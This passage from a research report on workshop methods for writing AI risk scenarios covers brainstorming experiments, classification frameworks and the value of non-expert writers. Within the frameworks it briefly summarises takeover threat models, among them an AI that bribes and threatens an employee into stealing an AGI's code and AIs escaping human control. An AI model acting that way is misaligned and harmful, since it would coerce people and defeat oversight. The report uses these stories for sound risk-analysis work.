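Waiting cut output by about half or more, even for students who could hear nothing while they waited. That counts against the explanations that listening makes people forget their ideas and that they fear what the group will think. A shortage of speaking time doesn't explain the loss either, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the ordinary groups' sessions. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone holding on to one idea has less room to think of the next. Later research, summarised in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), found that waiting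 does interfere with thinking.

Each condition in the table had only three groups of four, so the averages are imprecise. However, the difference between waiting and not waiting is much larger than the other differences, and it fits the earlier experiments. Diehl and Stroebe therefore recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

### Does writing solve the problem?

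If waiting is the main problem, people should do better when they write their ideas down. In 1994, Stroebe and Diehl reviewed attempts to overcome blocking and found that even the most successful had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. They thought people kept believing in group discussion because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

Brainwriting is the simplest way to exchange ideas without talking. In a version that the British Psychological Society (BPS) describes, four people write on slips of paper in silence and pass them round, each reading the slip and adding an idea. Once a slip has four ideas, it goes in the middle of the table for everyone to see. The group can repeat this up to 25 times. Members then go to the corners of the room and try to recall as many ideas as they can, which encourages them to pay attention to what others wrote. Finally,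 they spend 15 minutes alone looking for more ideas. In a 2000 study by Paulus and Yang, students who used the technique invented more novel uses for a paper clip than a comparison group. Paulus and colleagues also report that a short session of written sharing in one of their own workshops produced twice as many ideas as talking.

Electronic brainstorming does the same thing on networked computers and is the closest of these methods to a shared document. In *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992) tested it on 120 undergraduates in Canada, in groups of two, four or six, and on 144 in Arizona, in groups of six or twelve. Every group brainstormed both by typing and by talking. In both experiments, the larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas when they typed, and they preferred typing. The method made less difference in the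 smaller groups.

That experiment shows that large groups should type instead of talking. It doesn't show that members should see each other's ideas, which would require a comparison with people typing alone. Researchers disagreed on that question in 1999. Dennis and Valacich, in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* (1999), conceded that the benefits are an illusion for small groups, whose members might do better alone, but they saw clear benefits over both talking and nominal groups for groups of nine or more. Pinsonneault and colleagues, in *Electronic Brainstorming* (1999), considered the evidence for any advantage over nominal groups weak, and said in their reply to Dennis and Valacich that this applied to large groups too.

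Group size could plausibly matter because twelve people working alone will all spend time on the same obvious ideas, whereas people who can see a shared list can skip what is already there. The advantage of sharing would then appear late in a session, once the obvious ideas have run out. *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming*, a later study by Dennis and others, found something like this, with nominal groups producing more ideas than electronic groups in the first part of the session and fewer in the last part. For a shared document, knowing when that change happens may be more useful than knowing which method produces more ideas overall.

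### What seeing other people's ideas does

Someone else's idea can remind people of things they would not have thought of alone, which is the benefit Osborn had in mind. It can also cause fixation, in which people stay close to what they have just read. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) summarises three experiments in which Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith measured fixation. They gave students 20 minutes at a computer to list ways to improve Texas A&M University.

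In the first experiment, students who could read three others' ideas in a chat window produced fewer ideas, in fewer categories, than nominal groups. Nobody had to wait to type, so production blocking can't easily explain the result. In the second experiment, each student had one partner, who secretly worked for the researchers and sent between one and 20 typical ideas on popular subjects such as food and transport. Students who saw many of these ideas produced roughly as many of their own as the other students, but their ideas were less novel and covered fewer categories. They had explored the subjects they read about in more depth and neglected the rest.

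This kind of narrowing would be easy to miss in a set of AI scenarios. Suppose the first three entries in a shared document are about AI-designed pandemics. Later writers might add a dozen more, each with a different pathogen or culprit, while nobody writes about AI systems gradually taking over a government's work. The group would look productive, and few entries would be redundant under a strict definition, but the set would cover too few kinds of risk.

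Exploring one subject in depth can also be useful. People tend to think of the most common ideas first, and *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* reports that exploring a category thoroughly leads to more original ideas. An organiser who has plenty of pandemic scenarios but wants less obvious ones might therefore show a group everything written so far on pandemics. Paulus and colleagues recommend dividing a problem into parts and taking each in turn, which lets people explore each part in depth without neglecting the others.

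A short break can help people move beyond ideas they have seen. In Kohn and Smith's third experiment, students read typical ideas during the first half of the session, and some then spent five minutes on an unrelated task. In the second half, the students who took this break produced 86 per cent more ideas, in 57 per cent more categories, than those who carried on without one. Students who had seen no ideas did not benefit from the break. Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes the findings on breaks as mixed, so these percentages probably overstate the benefit.

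People may also cope better with a few ideas at a time. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* cites an experiment in which groups became more productive when members had fewer ideas to process at once.

### Working alone first and then together

Most of these studies count ideas, but an organisation that will act on only a few needs the best ones to be good. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, explain why the number still matters. They treat each idea as a random draw from a range of possible quality. If F(z) is the chance that a single idea is no better than quality z, the chance that none of n independent ideas is better than z is F(z)^n, which shrinks as n grows. If one idea in 20 is outstanding, a group with 12 ideas has a 46 per cent chance of having at least one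 outstanding idea, and a group with 28 has a 76 per cent chance. A higher average quality also helps, and more variation normally does too, because a process that produces many terrible ideas and one superb one can beat a process whose ideas are all decent.

The calculation assumes that the ideas are independent. Ten versions of the same scenario are closer to one draw than to ten.

Girotra and colleagues recruited 44 students from a product design course, all trained in generating ideas. In groups of four, the students thought up products for a sports company or for a maker of dormitory furnishings. Each student tried two procedures. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, which the researchers called the hybrid, members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. After each procedure, the group had five more minutes to agree on its five best ideas. A panel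 of 41 business students rated the commercial value of all 443 ideas from 1 to 10, and each idea received at least 20 ratings. In addition, 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy the products.

| | Alone, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Average business value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average business value of the five highest-rated ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
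| Average business value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

The hybrid groups produced more than twice as many ideas as the other groups, and their best ideas were clearly better, but most of this advantage disappeared when groups had to choose among their ideas. By business value, the five ideas that hybrid groups picked were no better than their average idea, and the small difference from the other groups' picks could have been chance. Customers rated the hybrid groups' picks higher, at 4.95 against 4.63, but these were also close to average for all the ideas the groups had produced. Students who ranked their own ideas before the discussion agreed with the judges more than the groups did.

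Girotra and colleagues also tested Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Coders scored each idea for how much it had in common with the one before it. Groups that worked together throughout built on earlier ideas more often, but the ideas they built this way were no better than the rest, and in one analysis they were worse.

The main result calls for caution because an earlier draft of the same paper reported the opposite. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, the draft found that working together in teams "significantly outperforms" the hybrid at producing the best ideas. Terwiesch explained that result too, saying it made sense because the most successful creative firms mostly brainstorm in teams. The finding that the hybrid produces more ideas agrees with decades of other experiments, but the claim about the best ideas needs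 support from other researchers before anyone relies on it heavily.

*Asynchronous brainstorming in an industrial setting*, a study of employees at a technology company, also seems to contradict the advice to start alone. People who used brainwriting as a group first and then worked alone did better than people who did the reverse. The two findings may be compatible. Only those who finished alone had time to use what they had read. A session could include time alone at the start for independent ideas, and again at the end for ideas prompted by other people's entries.

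Groups seem to be better at improving existing ideas. BPS reports an experiment by Kohn, Paulus and Choi in which people combined existing ideas into new ones. When the starting ideas were commonplace, people who collaborated produced combinations that raters judged to have more impact. The Association for Psychological Science's *There's a Better Way to Brainstorm* similarly reports that groups are good at developing earlier ideas into high-quality ones. Girotra and colleagues measured something different, since their participants built on whatever someone had just said while still trying to come up with new products.

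### How far the results apply to AI futures

The tasks in these experiments are far simpler than writing an AI scenario. Anyone can suggest a use for a paper clip without specialist knowledge, and a suggestion about university food doesn't have to explain how one event leads to another. Someone writing a scenario about a cyberattack may need to know what AI systems can do, how power companies protect their networks and how a government would respond. More time alone won't supply knowledge the writer lacks. The participants were also mostly students who had just met and would never have to use the results.

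Collaboration does better in studies of real creative work. Girotra and colleagues cite Singh and Fleming's research on patents, in which inventors who collaborated had fewer bad ideas and more very good ones than those who worked alone, judging by how often later patents cited theirs. Nobody could control how much time each group spent, so the collaborators may have put in more work. The patents are therefore poor evidence about how to use 12 people for an afternoon, but they do suggest that collaboration helps on problems that take months and need several kinds of expertise.

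Looking for fraud is closer to looking for AI risks, because people have to imagine how someone might cause harm and whether it could really happen. In *Internal Auditors' Fraud Judgments*, auditors who brainstormed in groups identified fewer fraud risks than nominal groups but more high-quality ones. The first half of that result matches the experiments on students. The second half suggests that discussion is more valuable when people can use professional knowledge to reject weak ideas. (A field experiment on the same subject, Hunton and Gold-Nöteberg (2010), in *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures*, also favoured nominal groups over open discussion, but it has the status of a retracted paper and should not count as evidence.)

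In the 2026 workshops, AI practitioners brainstormed risks, a task much closer to scenario writing, but the workshops mainly tested what language models add. Participants in Lifland's scenario workshop generally valued the writing more than the discussion. This fits the experiments, though people's opinions on this question are unreliable. Paulus and colleagues note that participants enjoy brainstorming aloud and believe it works.

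Production blocking probably applies to AI scenarios, because it comes from taking turns, whatever the subject. It may be worse for scenarios, since they take longer to explain than a use for a paper clip. Fixation seems likely to apply too. The results on quality are the hardest to transfer, because none of the raters judged whether a chain of events was plausible.

### When to hide entries, and how large a group should be

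Organisers should keep entries hidden while people write their first ideas. Early in a session, people have plenty of their own ideas and gain little from reading other people's. Hiding entries also keeps repeated themes informative, because nobody can have copied them from another entry.

The opening round should ask for short entries of a sentence or two. Paulus and colleagues report that groups produce far more ideas when they are told not to elaborate or tell stories. Writers can expand the promising entries later, once the group has seen how much of the range of scenarios the entries cover.

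A facilitator should reveal entries when people begin to run out of ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, groups had expressed more than 90 per cent of their ideas after 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes, and individuals reached that point earlier. Writers of AI scenarios will need longer, so the facilitator should watch for people who have stopped typing instead of copying those times. Showing a small selection is probably better than showing the whole document. Kohn and Smith caused fixation by showing people typical ideas from popular categories, so the facilitator should favour unusual entries, or show only a list of subjects that nobody has covered.

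After reading each other's scenarios, people need a short break and more time to write alone. The half-day agenda in the previous section would follow this evidence more closely if the second break came after the mapping exercise, before participants write new scenarios.

People work harder when they know someone will count their contributions, but they may censor themselves if they fear being judged individually. Someone who works at an AI company has more to fear than a student discussing a less sensitive topic, such as suburbs. A reasonable compromise is to count each person's entries under a code and show the text to the group without names. If even the organiser should not know who wrote what, it is better to accept that people will work somewhat less hard.

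The right group size depends on what the group is doing. A hidden document can have as many contributors as the organisers can recruit, because they don't wait for each other or see each other's entries. As the number grows, though, more of them will write down the same obvious ideas. With nine or more contributors, it may help to show them the list after the first round, but researchers still disagree about this. Discussion groups should be much smaller. Paulus and colleagues advise using the smallest group that has the expertise the task requires, which might mean three or four people for most AI scenarios.

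Those small groups should discuss and improve the scenarios, but shouldn't have the final say on which to keep. Girotra's groups were poor judges of their own ideas, and *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* found that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. In a collection meant to cover neglected risks, that preference would remove many of the entries the organisers most wanted. The organisers could ask people who didn't write the scenarios to rate them separately for plausibility and novelty, and keep some that score well on novelty even if nobody in the groups would have voted for them.

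## Which frameworks lead writers to different scenarios?

Hiding entries stops people from copying one another, but they may still write the same story. People usually think of the most common ideas first, and people who worry about AI have often read the same books and reports. Critch and Russell noted in *TASRA* (2023) that most research papers on extinction and other society-wide risks had dealt with a single misaligned advanced AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from what people want. Without guidance, a group of 12 could easily write six versions of that story and several more about a race between the United States and China.

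Experts may expect futures that differ from the familiar plot in which one AI system suddenly takes over. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked 79 people to rate how likely various features of future AI were. On average, respondents rated a very sudden leap in capability at 45 out of 100 and a more moderate one at 55. They rated a world in which one group controls advanced AI at 38 and a world in which several powers have it at 66. A group that wrote only about the familiar plot would have neglected the futures these respondents thought likelier, though some of them had only basic knowledge of the subject and much has changed since 2022.

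A framework gives writers a starting point they might not have chosen. Each framework varies a few features of the story, and writers fill in the rest out of habit, so organisers need to know which features their framework varies.

### Decision trees

A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort scenarios into categories. Organisers can also work backwards by asking someone to write a scenario for each category.

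Critch and Tsimerman use a tree to sort futures in which AI is involved in the deaths of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the deaths were intended and, if so, by whom. This gives five categories, each with one story.

| Who intended to kill? | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. |
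| States | Governments program fleets of armed drones to attack when an enemy crosses a "red line". One automatic counterattack triggers another until a world war kills almost everyone. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with their own governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff and as a bargaining chip. |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity to die out practise in simulated worlds until their plan works. |
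| AI | A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into stealing an AGI's code. The two systems take over and eventually use the surviving people as raw material. |

A scenario counts as intentional if someone means to kill some people and almost everyone dies as a result. The drone story therefore counts as intentional even if none of its governments wanted human extinction.

Some scenarios fit more than one category. If a government secretly gives a doomsday cult a pathogen that an AI designed, and both want people to die, the scenario fits both "states" and "individuals". Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario only in the first category that fits, so none is counted twice. States come before individuals, so this scenario counts under states.

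The rule makes counting easier, but the counts depend on the order of the categories. A scenario in which a terrorist and an AI both intend to kill goes under "individuals", so the AI category will look smaller than it would if it came first. People can also disagree about which category a scenario fits. In Critch and Tsimerman's own AI story, people who accept the new rulers fight a world war against people who don't, and few survive. A reader could argue that people had already killed almost everyone intentionally, which would put the story in an earlier category.

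The five categories cover every possible case, because either nobody intended to kill or somebody did, but five stories don't cover every scenario within them. For example, an AI that intends to kill might spread a disease, forge a warning of a nuclear attack or wait 50 years until people depend on it for food. The stories can also share features that the tree doesn't vary, such as the self-sufficient machines in four of the five.

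The tree also omits some outcomes. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. The tree also doesn't cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, because that isn't an omnicide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment separately. A group that cares about all three could add a question about the outcome.

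Critch and Russell's earlier tree covers any harm to society as a whole. They borrowed the approach from safety engineers, who start with a failure and divide its possible causes until they have left no gaps. Their questions concern the people who made the technology:

1. Was one identifiable group mainly responsible for creating it? If not, the harm is a case of "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was "bigger than expected".
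3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

The two trees classify the same futures differently. In Critch and Russell's best-known story, automated companies increasingly trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs no people and eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Nobody is uniquely responsible, so the story belongs to their first type. In Critch and Tsimerman's tree, it would go under "nobody". That category covers any omnicide that neither people nor AI intended, including those caused by a company that ignored the risks. Critch and Russell have no category for an AI's own intentions, so they would classify the social media AI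 by what its makers had expected.

Writers who follow *TASRA* will therefore think more about careless companies and unforeseen effects, while those who follow the later tree will think more about killers. Critch and Russell wrote seven stories, but none about weaponisation by criminals or states. They thought readers could easily imagine criminal misuse. That was reasonable for a paper meant to explain unfamiliar risks, but an organiser who wants broad coverage should ask for those stories too.

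When announcing *TASRA* online, Critch hoped it would show that logically exhaustive arguments help identify risks. *TASRA* also warns that such arguments can be useless. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but provide no insight. Organisers should choose questions whose answers would change the story or what people could do to prevent the disaster.

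### Two axes

A simpler method is to choose two important uncertainties, draw them as axes and write a scenario for each of the four quadrants. The axes should be reasonably independent. If fast progress always led to one dominant developer, the quadrant for fast progress with many developers would be empty.

*The future of AI*, written mainly for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places five scenarios on two axes. The first is whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress remains gradual. The second is whether a single actor dominates advanced AI development or many compete. The think tank also estimated how quickly the computing power used for the largest training runs would grow. These estimates roughly order the scenarios by speed, although the think tank warns that more computing power doesn't always mean more capable AI.

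| Scenario | Initial yearly growth in training compute | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | AI settles into useful but narrow applications, and development becomes more decentralised. |
| Big AI | 3 times | A few companies sell capable AI agents and come to dominate the market. |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | A major AI incident slows development. |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | Rivalry between the United States and China leads to war or a long stand-off. |
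| Take-off | 3.5 times | AI speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent. |

With five scenarios and only four quadrants, at least two scenarios must share a quadrant and differ in something besides the axes. Each scenario also has two endings, so its position on the axes doesn't determine how it ends. In one ending of Plateau, investors lose interest and people calmly adapt to cheap, widely available AI. In the other, a last big training run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model openly. Someone then removes its safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of automated hacking.

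Two axes are easy to explain, and a group can fill the quadrants in an afternoon. But the axes leave everything else to the writers. If they all assume that the leading developer is American, it will be American in all four quadrants.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows more than two dimensions. Organisers list the dimensions, give each one a few possible values and write out every combination. They then compare the values two at a time and strike out every combination containing two values that can't both be true. Each remaining combination outlines a scenario.

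For example, Critch and Tsimerman's five answers about intent, two speeds of AI progress and two degrees of concentration give 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations, or cells. Suppose "concentrated" means that one organisation controls every use of advanced AI when the disaster begins, and "spread" means anything else. Individuals acting on their own can't use advanced AI for an attack in a concentrated world, because the organisation wouldn't control that use. Ruling out this pairing of individual attackers with concentrated AI removes two cells, one for each speed, and leaves 18.

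The organisers can now divide the cells among 12 writers, here labelled A to L:

| Who intends to kill? | Fast, concentrated | Fast, spread | Gradual, concentrated | Gradual, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, H | B, G | C, J | D, K |
| States | E, L | F, I | C, G | D, H |
| Institutions | E, I | F, J | A, K | B, L |
| Individuals | removed | A, J | removed | B, K |
| AI | C, L | D, I | E, H | F, G |

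Everyone writes three one-paragraph scenarios, each with a different answer about intent. Every cell gets two writers, who don't see each other's work. If they write much the same story, it is probably the obvious one for that cell, and the organisers can ask for another.

Writers D and K might produce something like the production web for the top right cell. C and J have a less familiar combination, in which progress is gradual, one organisation controls advanced AI and nobody intends to kill. They might imagine that one company's system has managed most of the world's farming for 30 years. A fault ruins several harvests, and too few people still know how to grow food without the system.

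Which cells can be removed depends on the definitions. If "concentrated" meant only that one developer was far ahead, an employee could secretly misuse that developer's AI, and removing the pair would lose that scenario. Under the stricter definition, the same story belongs in a "spread" cell. Organisers should therefore write the definitions down first and ask whether anyone can think of a story for a pair before they remove it.

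### How two teams applied it to AI

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis to create its five scenarios. Its account of the method lists 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. The team set aside factors that mainly drove or followed from others, such as a global recession or job losses, and kept nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. This gives 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers.

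The team then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four of its rules:

- It ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought only the rapid gains from automation would make AI a high enough security priority. Governments might, however, start racing because they expect automation.
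- It left out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It didn't think this unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios.
- It dropped combinations with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, since alignment seemed less urgent there.
- Unless countries had signed a safety agreement, it ruled out a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else when the American lead over China was less than a year. Taken literally, the definitions allow both if the leading developer is Chinese, so the rule removed that possibility too.

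Applied strictly, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten storylines by grouping similar combinations and choosing the ones it thought policymakers most needed. The method made the team consider a wide range of futures, but human judgement determined most of the final selection.

The team drafted the scenarios year by year and then consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, leaving out people with direct ties to industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some sent further comments until April 2025. At first, the arms race led to acute conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, the team also added a Take-off ending in which development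 is spread across more countries. Review added variety here because the team kept old versions alongside new ones, although it can also make scenarios more conventional.

Kilian and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 14 dimensions that included the speed of progress, the type of developer, the strength of international governance and the main technical risk. Each dimension had three or four values, which gave 15,116,544 possible combinations. That was too many outlines to read, so the researchers worked with pairs of values instead. They kept 1,120 pairs and averaged the survey ratings for the two values in each. They then used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar data, to sort the pairs into four clusters, each of which became a scenario.

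This made the task manageable, but features with similar ratings don't necessarily belong together, since two developments can be equally likely and equally harmful without ever happening in the same world. Also, only 42 people completed the questions about impact, which many found harder than those about likelihood. In a forum discussion of what appears to be the same project, the researcher, writing as Kakili, called the survey "rather ambiguous". A small group would do better to choose three or four dimensions and discuss the pairs itself.

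Groups can take their dimensions from existing classifications. Chin's (2025) *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six types of catastrophic risk on seven dimensions, including intent, reach and whether one or several actors are involved. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* classifies risks by how, when and why they occur. *Classification of global catastrophic risks connected with artificial intelligence* sorts catastrophes by stage of AI development, according to whether they happen before an AI starts to improve itself, while it is escaping human control or after it has taken over the world. That classification led to several dozen scenarios. Adding timing as a dimension would help a group that always puts the disaster at the moment of takeover.

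### Measuring the variety of a small set

A group can use the same grid to measure how varied its scenarios are. The simplest measure is the share of cells that contain at least one scenario. Another is the average number of dimensions on which a pair of scenarios differs. The example above has three dimensions (intent, speed and concentration), so each pair can differ on 0 to 3 of them.

Suppose 12 people each write a scenario freely. Eight describe an AI that intends to kill in a fast, concentrated world. Three describe states at war in a fast, spread world, and one describes an accident in a gradual, spread world. Together they fill 3 of the 18 cells. The distances across the 66 pairs of scenarios total 78, an average of 1.18. If the 12 scenarios instead filled every cell in the "nobody", "states" and "institutions" rows, the average would be 1.82.

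Organisers should check which cells are empty as well as the number of filled cells and the average distance, because neither number is enough by itself. If six people wrote one story and the other six wrote a story that differed on all three dimensions, the average distance would be 1.64, even though the set contained only two kinds of scenario. The set that filled 12 cells also has a serious gap, because it contains no scenario in which individuals or AI intend to kill.

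These measures treat all differences as equally important and ignore anything outside the grid. They can miss that stories in different cells have the same plot, or that stories in one cell have little in common. Checking for this requires reading the stories or comparing their texts with the methods described in a later section.

### The Futures Wheel, personas and random prompts

Trees and grids mostly start from a type of future and leave the writer to explain how it comes about. A Futures Wheel starts from one change and works forward:

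1. The group writes the change in the middle of a large sheet of paper.
2. Around it, people write what would follow directly.
3. In a second ring, they write what would follow from each of those consequences, and in a third ring they do the same again.
4. They choose a path from the centre to the edge and turn it into a scenario.

If every step has three consequences, the rings contain 3, 9 and 27 entries, which gives 27 paths. One path could resemble a story in *TASRA*. The central change is that more than half of people in their twenties use a free chatbot for advice about stress. In the first ring, groups of friends all receive the same advice, often to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. In the second, leaving a job or a degree seems normal to them because their friends are considering it too. In the third, whole groups leave together, and unemployment rises. Another path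 might begin with criminals distributing an altered copy of the chatbot that tricks people into sending money.

A futures wheel helps writers find indirect effects, which people often miss when they begin with a disaster. But every path starts from the same change, so writers can easily miss disasters that require two unrelated changes. The outer entries may also be far-fetched, since every extra step makes a path less likely. Several small groups with different central changes will produce more variety than one group with a very large wheel.

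Personas change whose experience the story follows. Each writer plays someone such as a hospital manager, an insurer or a minister in a small country, and works out what that person would notice, want and do. This brings in people who rarely appear in stories about AI companies and superpowers. It can also produce stereotypes, since an AI researcher who imagines being a farmer still knows little about farming. The next section considers whether it is better to invite people with direct experience of these roles.

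Jo Lindsay Walton's *Connections*, a storytelling game created for a workshop in December 2018, combines characters with random prompts. Three to six players draw cards that link each player to both neighbours through a relationship, a goal, an object and a place. They develop characters from these links and act out scenes. Halfway through, they roll three dice to choose an event from a table and discuss how it changes the story. The events include a pandemic, a supervolcano and the European Union putting AI in charge of defence decisions.

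Using dice to choose the event makes it hard for players to stick to the plot they had planned. But the odds in the table are very uneven. Of the 216 ways that three dice can land, 27 add up to 10, the total that triggers a vote to end elections in Britain or the United States. Only one adds up to 3, which triggers severe damage to the internet. An organiser who wants every event to be equally likely could draw numbered cards instead.

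Dice also determine how each character's story ends, on a scale from catastrophic to ideal. A character who has had two bad scenes is as likely to end happily as one who has had two good ones. Walton wanted such reversals to test players' imagination, but a writer of risk scenarios would have to explain what caused them.

At the first playtest, four groups of three to five people produced very different stories. One was about settling Antarctica after several pandemics, and another involved AI governance, manipulated memories and criminals who used animals. Walton found the stories "big, bold, and a bit zany". Random prompts had moved people away from familiar AI plots, but some of the new material came from popular culture, such as Wakanda, the fictional country in Marvel's comics and films. Walton suspected a trade-off between free play and rigour, and suggested adding fact-checkers or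 spending an afternoon rewriting the stories to be as plausible as possible.

### Does a framework impose its author's assumptions?

The choice of questions, dimensions or prompts influences which scenarios people write. A grid organised by who intends to kill leads writers to look for a killer. Writers may also take a full grid to mean that they have thought of everything, when they have only filled the cells they were given. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to examine the unstated assumptions behind AI existential risk. They describe a debate centred on AI as a potentially autonomous agent that seeks power and seizes control. Dimensions taken from that debate are likely to carry the same assumptions.

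People who write freely also make assumptions, but these are harder to notice. A written framework at least lets others find mistakes. Readers can see that the Centre for Future Generations ruled out a Chinese front-runner, but only because it published its definitions and rules. If 12 people writing freely had never thought of one, readers would have nothing to check.

Using several frameworks in turn reduces the problem, because one may separate futures that another groups together. But the frameworks need to come from different people. Critch co-wrote both of the trees described here, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who ran the 2024 scenario workshop, were among the Centre's 20 experts. A group that used all three frameworks would therefore get less independent guidance than it might think.

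The half-day agenda for 12 people puts free writing before the grid, so participants record their own ideas before they see a framework. A group with more time could finish with a wheel or a random event unrelated to the grid's dimensions. Every grid should also have a space marked "other". If several people put scenarios there, the grid probably needs another dimension. This report covers experiments comparing structured methods with free-form sessions later, with the work on language models.

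## Does it matter who does the writing?

An AI researcher who plays a farmer has to guess what a farmer would notice, but a real farmer might not know what AI systems can do. When researchers have asked members of the public to write about the future of AI, the writers have described harms that earlier expert lists left out. They have also missed harms that experts regularly mention, and some of their proposed remedies would probably not work.

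### What experts and non-experts know

People tend to notice harms in the parts of life they know best. The developers of an AI hiring tool may think mostly about its error rate, while a job seeker may worry about having nobody to appeal to. Experts can also be biased. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, cite research in which people who had developed AI systems were too optimistic about them, even when the systems performed fairly badly.

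The case for having experts write scenarios is that they can better judge what is possible. A writer who doesn't know how companies train and test AI systems may invent an accident that existing safeguards would prevent, or overlook one that could happen despite them. Experts also know about harms that most users never see, such as the environmental damage from running large AI systems.

These arguments apply to different steps of a story. Suppose a company uses an AI system to forge evidence for a court case. A computer scientist can judge whether the system could produce a convincing forgery, but a court clerk is more likely to know whether anyone would check it. If either writes the story alone, one of the two steps will be a guess.

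### Three groups write about the news

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, recruited three groups of EU residents through an online survey platform. The first were ordinary news consumers. The second, "content creators", had worked in journalism, creative writing, marketing or communications. The third, "technology developers", worked in information technology, though not necessarily on AI.

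The researchers asked for a story of about 300 words on how generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) could harm the news environment five years from then. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and a plot that led to some impact. The main character had to belong to the writer's group. The researchers added this rule after a trial with 30 people, some of whom had trouble imagining unfamiliar characters. An expert who writes as a persona is likely to have the same trouble.

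The researchers collected 156 stories, 52 from each group, and discarded 20 that were off topic. Twelve of the off-topic stories came from news consumers and four from each of the other groups, so people without a related job may have found the task harder. They also removed 17 that showed signs of being rushed or written by a chatbot, which left 119.

Two of the researchers separately labelled the impacts in the same 30 stories, then agreed on a joint list. One of them then coded the other 89 stories and added labels for new impacts. The final list had 50 impacts, and the results record which groups mentioned each one.

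| Group | Stories | Impacts mentioned | Mentioned by no other group | Examples of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 | Harm to mental health, people giving up on the news |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 | Readers unable to tell journalism from advertising |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 | Hacking, loss of control over AI |

The table may exaggerate the differences between the groups. No group mentioned more than two thirds of the impacts, which seems to be strong evidence for inviting all three, but some impacts would appear in only one group by chance. An impact mentioned by only one of the 119 writers always will. If two writers mention it, there is a one in three chance that both belong to the same group, even if their jobs don't affect what they write. A fairer test would be to shuffle the writers into three random groups many times and count the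 impacts that only one group mentioned. If random groups often had about 20 of these too, the writers' jobs would explain little.

The instructions also influenced the results. A story whose main character is a news consumer will naturally deal with that person's well-being. Before writing, everyone had read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. Errors and bias were among the nine impacts that all three groups mentioned. This could be the fixation that Kohn and Smith found in brainstorming.

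A group's omissions can also be misleading. Copyright appeared as a harm only in news consumers' stories, although content creators have more to lose. The creators raised it later, when the researchers asked how to prevent the harms they had described. They may have cared about copyright but not found a place for it in a 300-word plot.

The most useful new material concerned people's livelihoods and motives. Earlier assessments of language models and image generators had concentrated on consumers and society, with less about the people who would have to work with the technology. In one story, a man called Alejandro must choose between writing an article with an unreliable AI tool and spending much longer on his own research. Other characters know the tools make mistakes but use them because they fear losing their jobs. Scenarios about more dangerous systems need the same kind of explanation,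 since readers will ask why sensible people relied on an AI they didn't trust.

None of the 119 writers mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts often list. The prompt had directed the writers to the news, so they may have known about these harms and thought them irrelevant. A group that relied on these stories alone would have missed these harms.

### Hopes and fears about chatbots

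For the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues analysed stories by 106 people in the United States. The writers had to describe how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society in the future, for better or worse. They then had to explain, in at least 50 words, why these impacts mattered to them and how the impacts related to their values. The researchers again developed their labels as they read. They also recorded whether each impact was desirable and whether it affected individuals or society.

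| | Impact on individuals | Impact on society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories | 5 stories |
| Undesirable | 40 stories | 26 stories |

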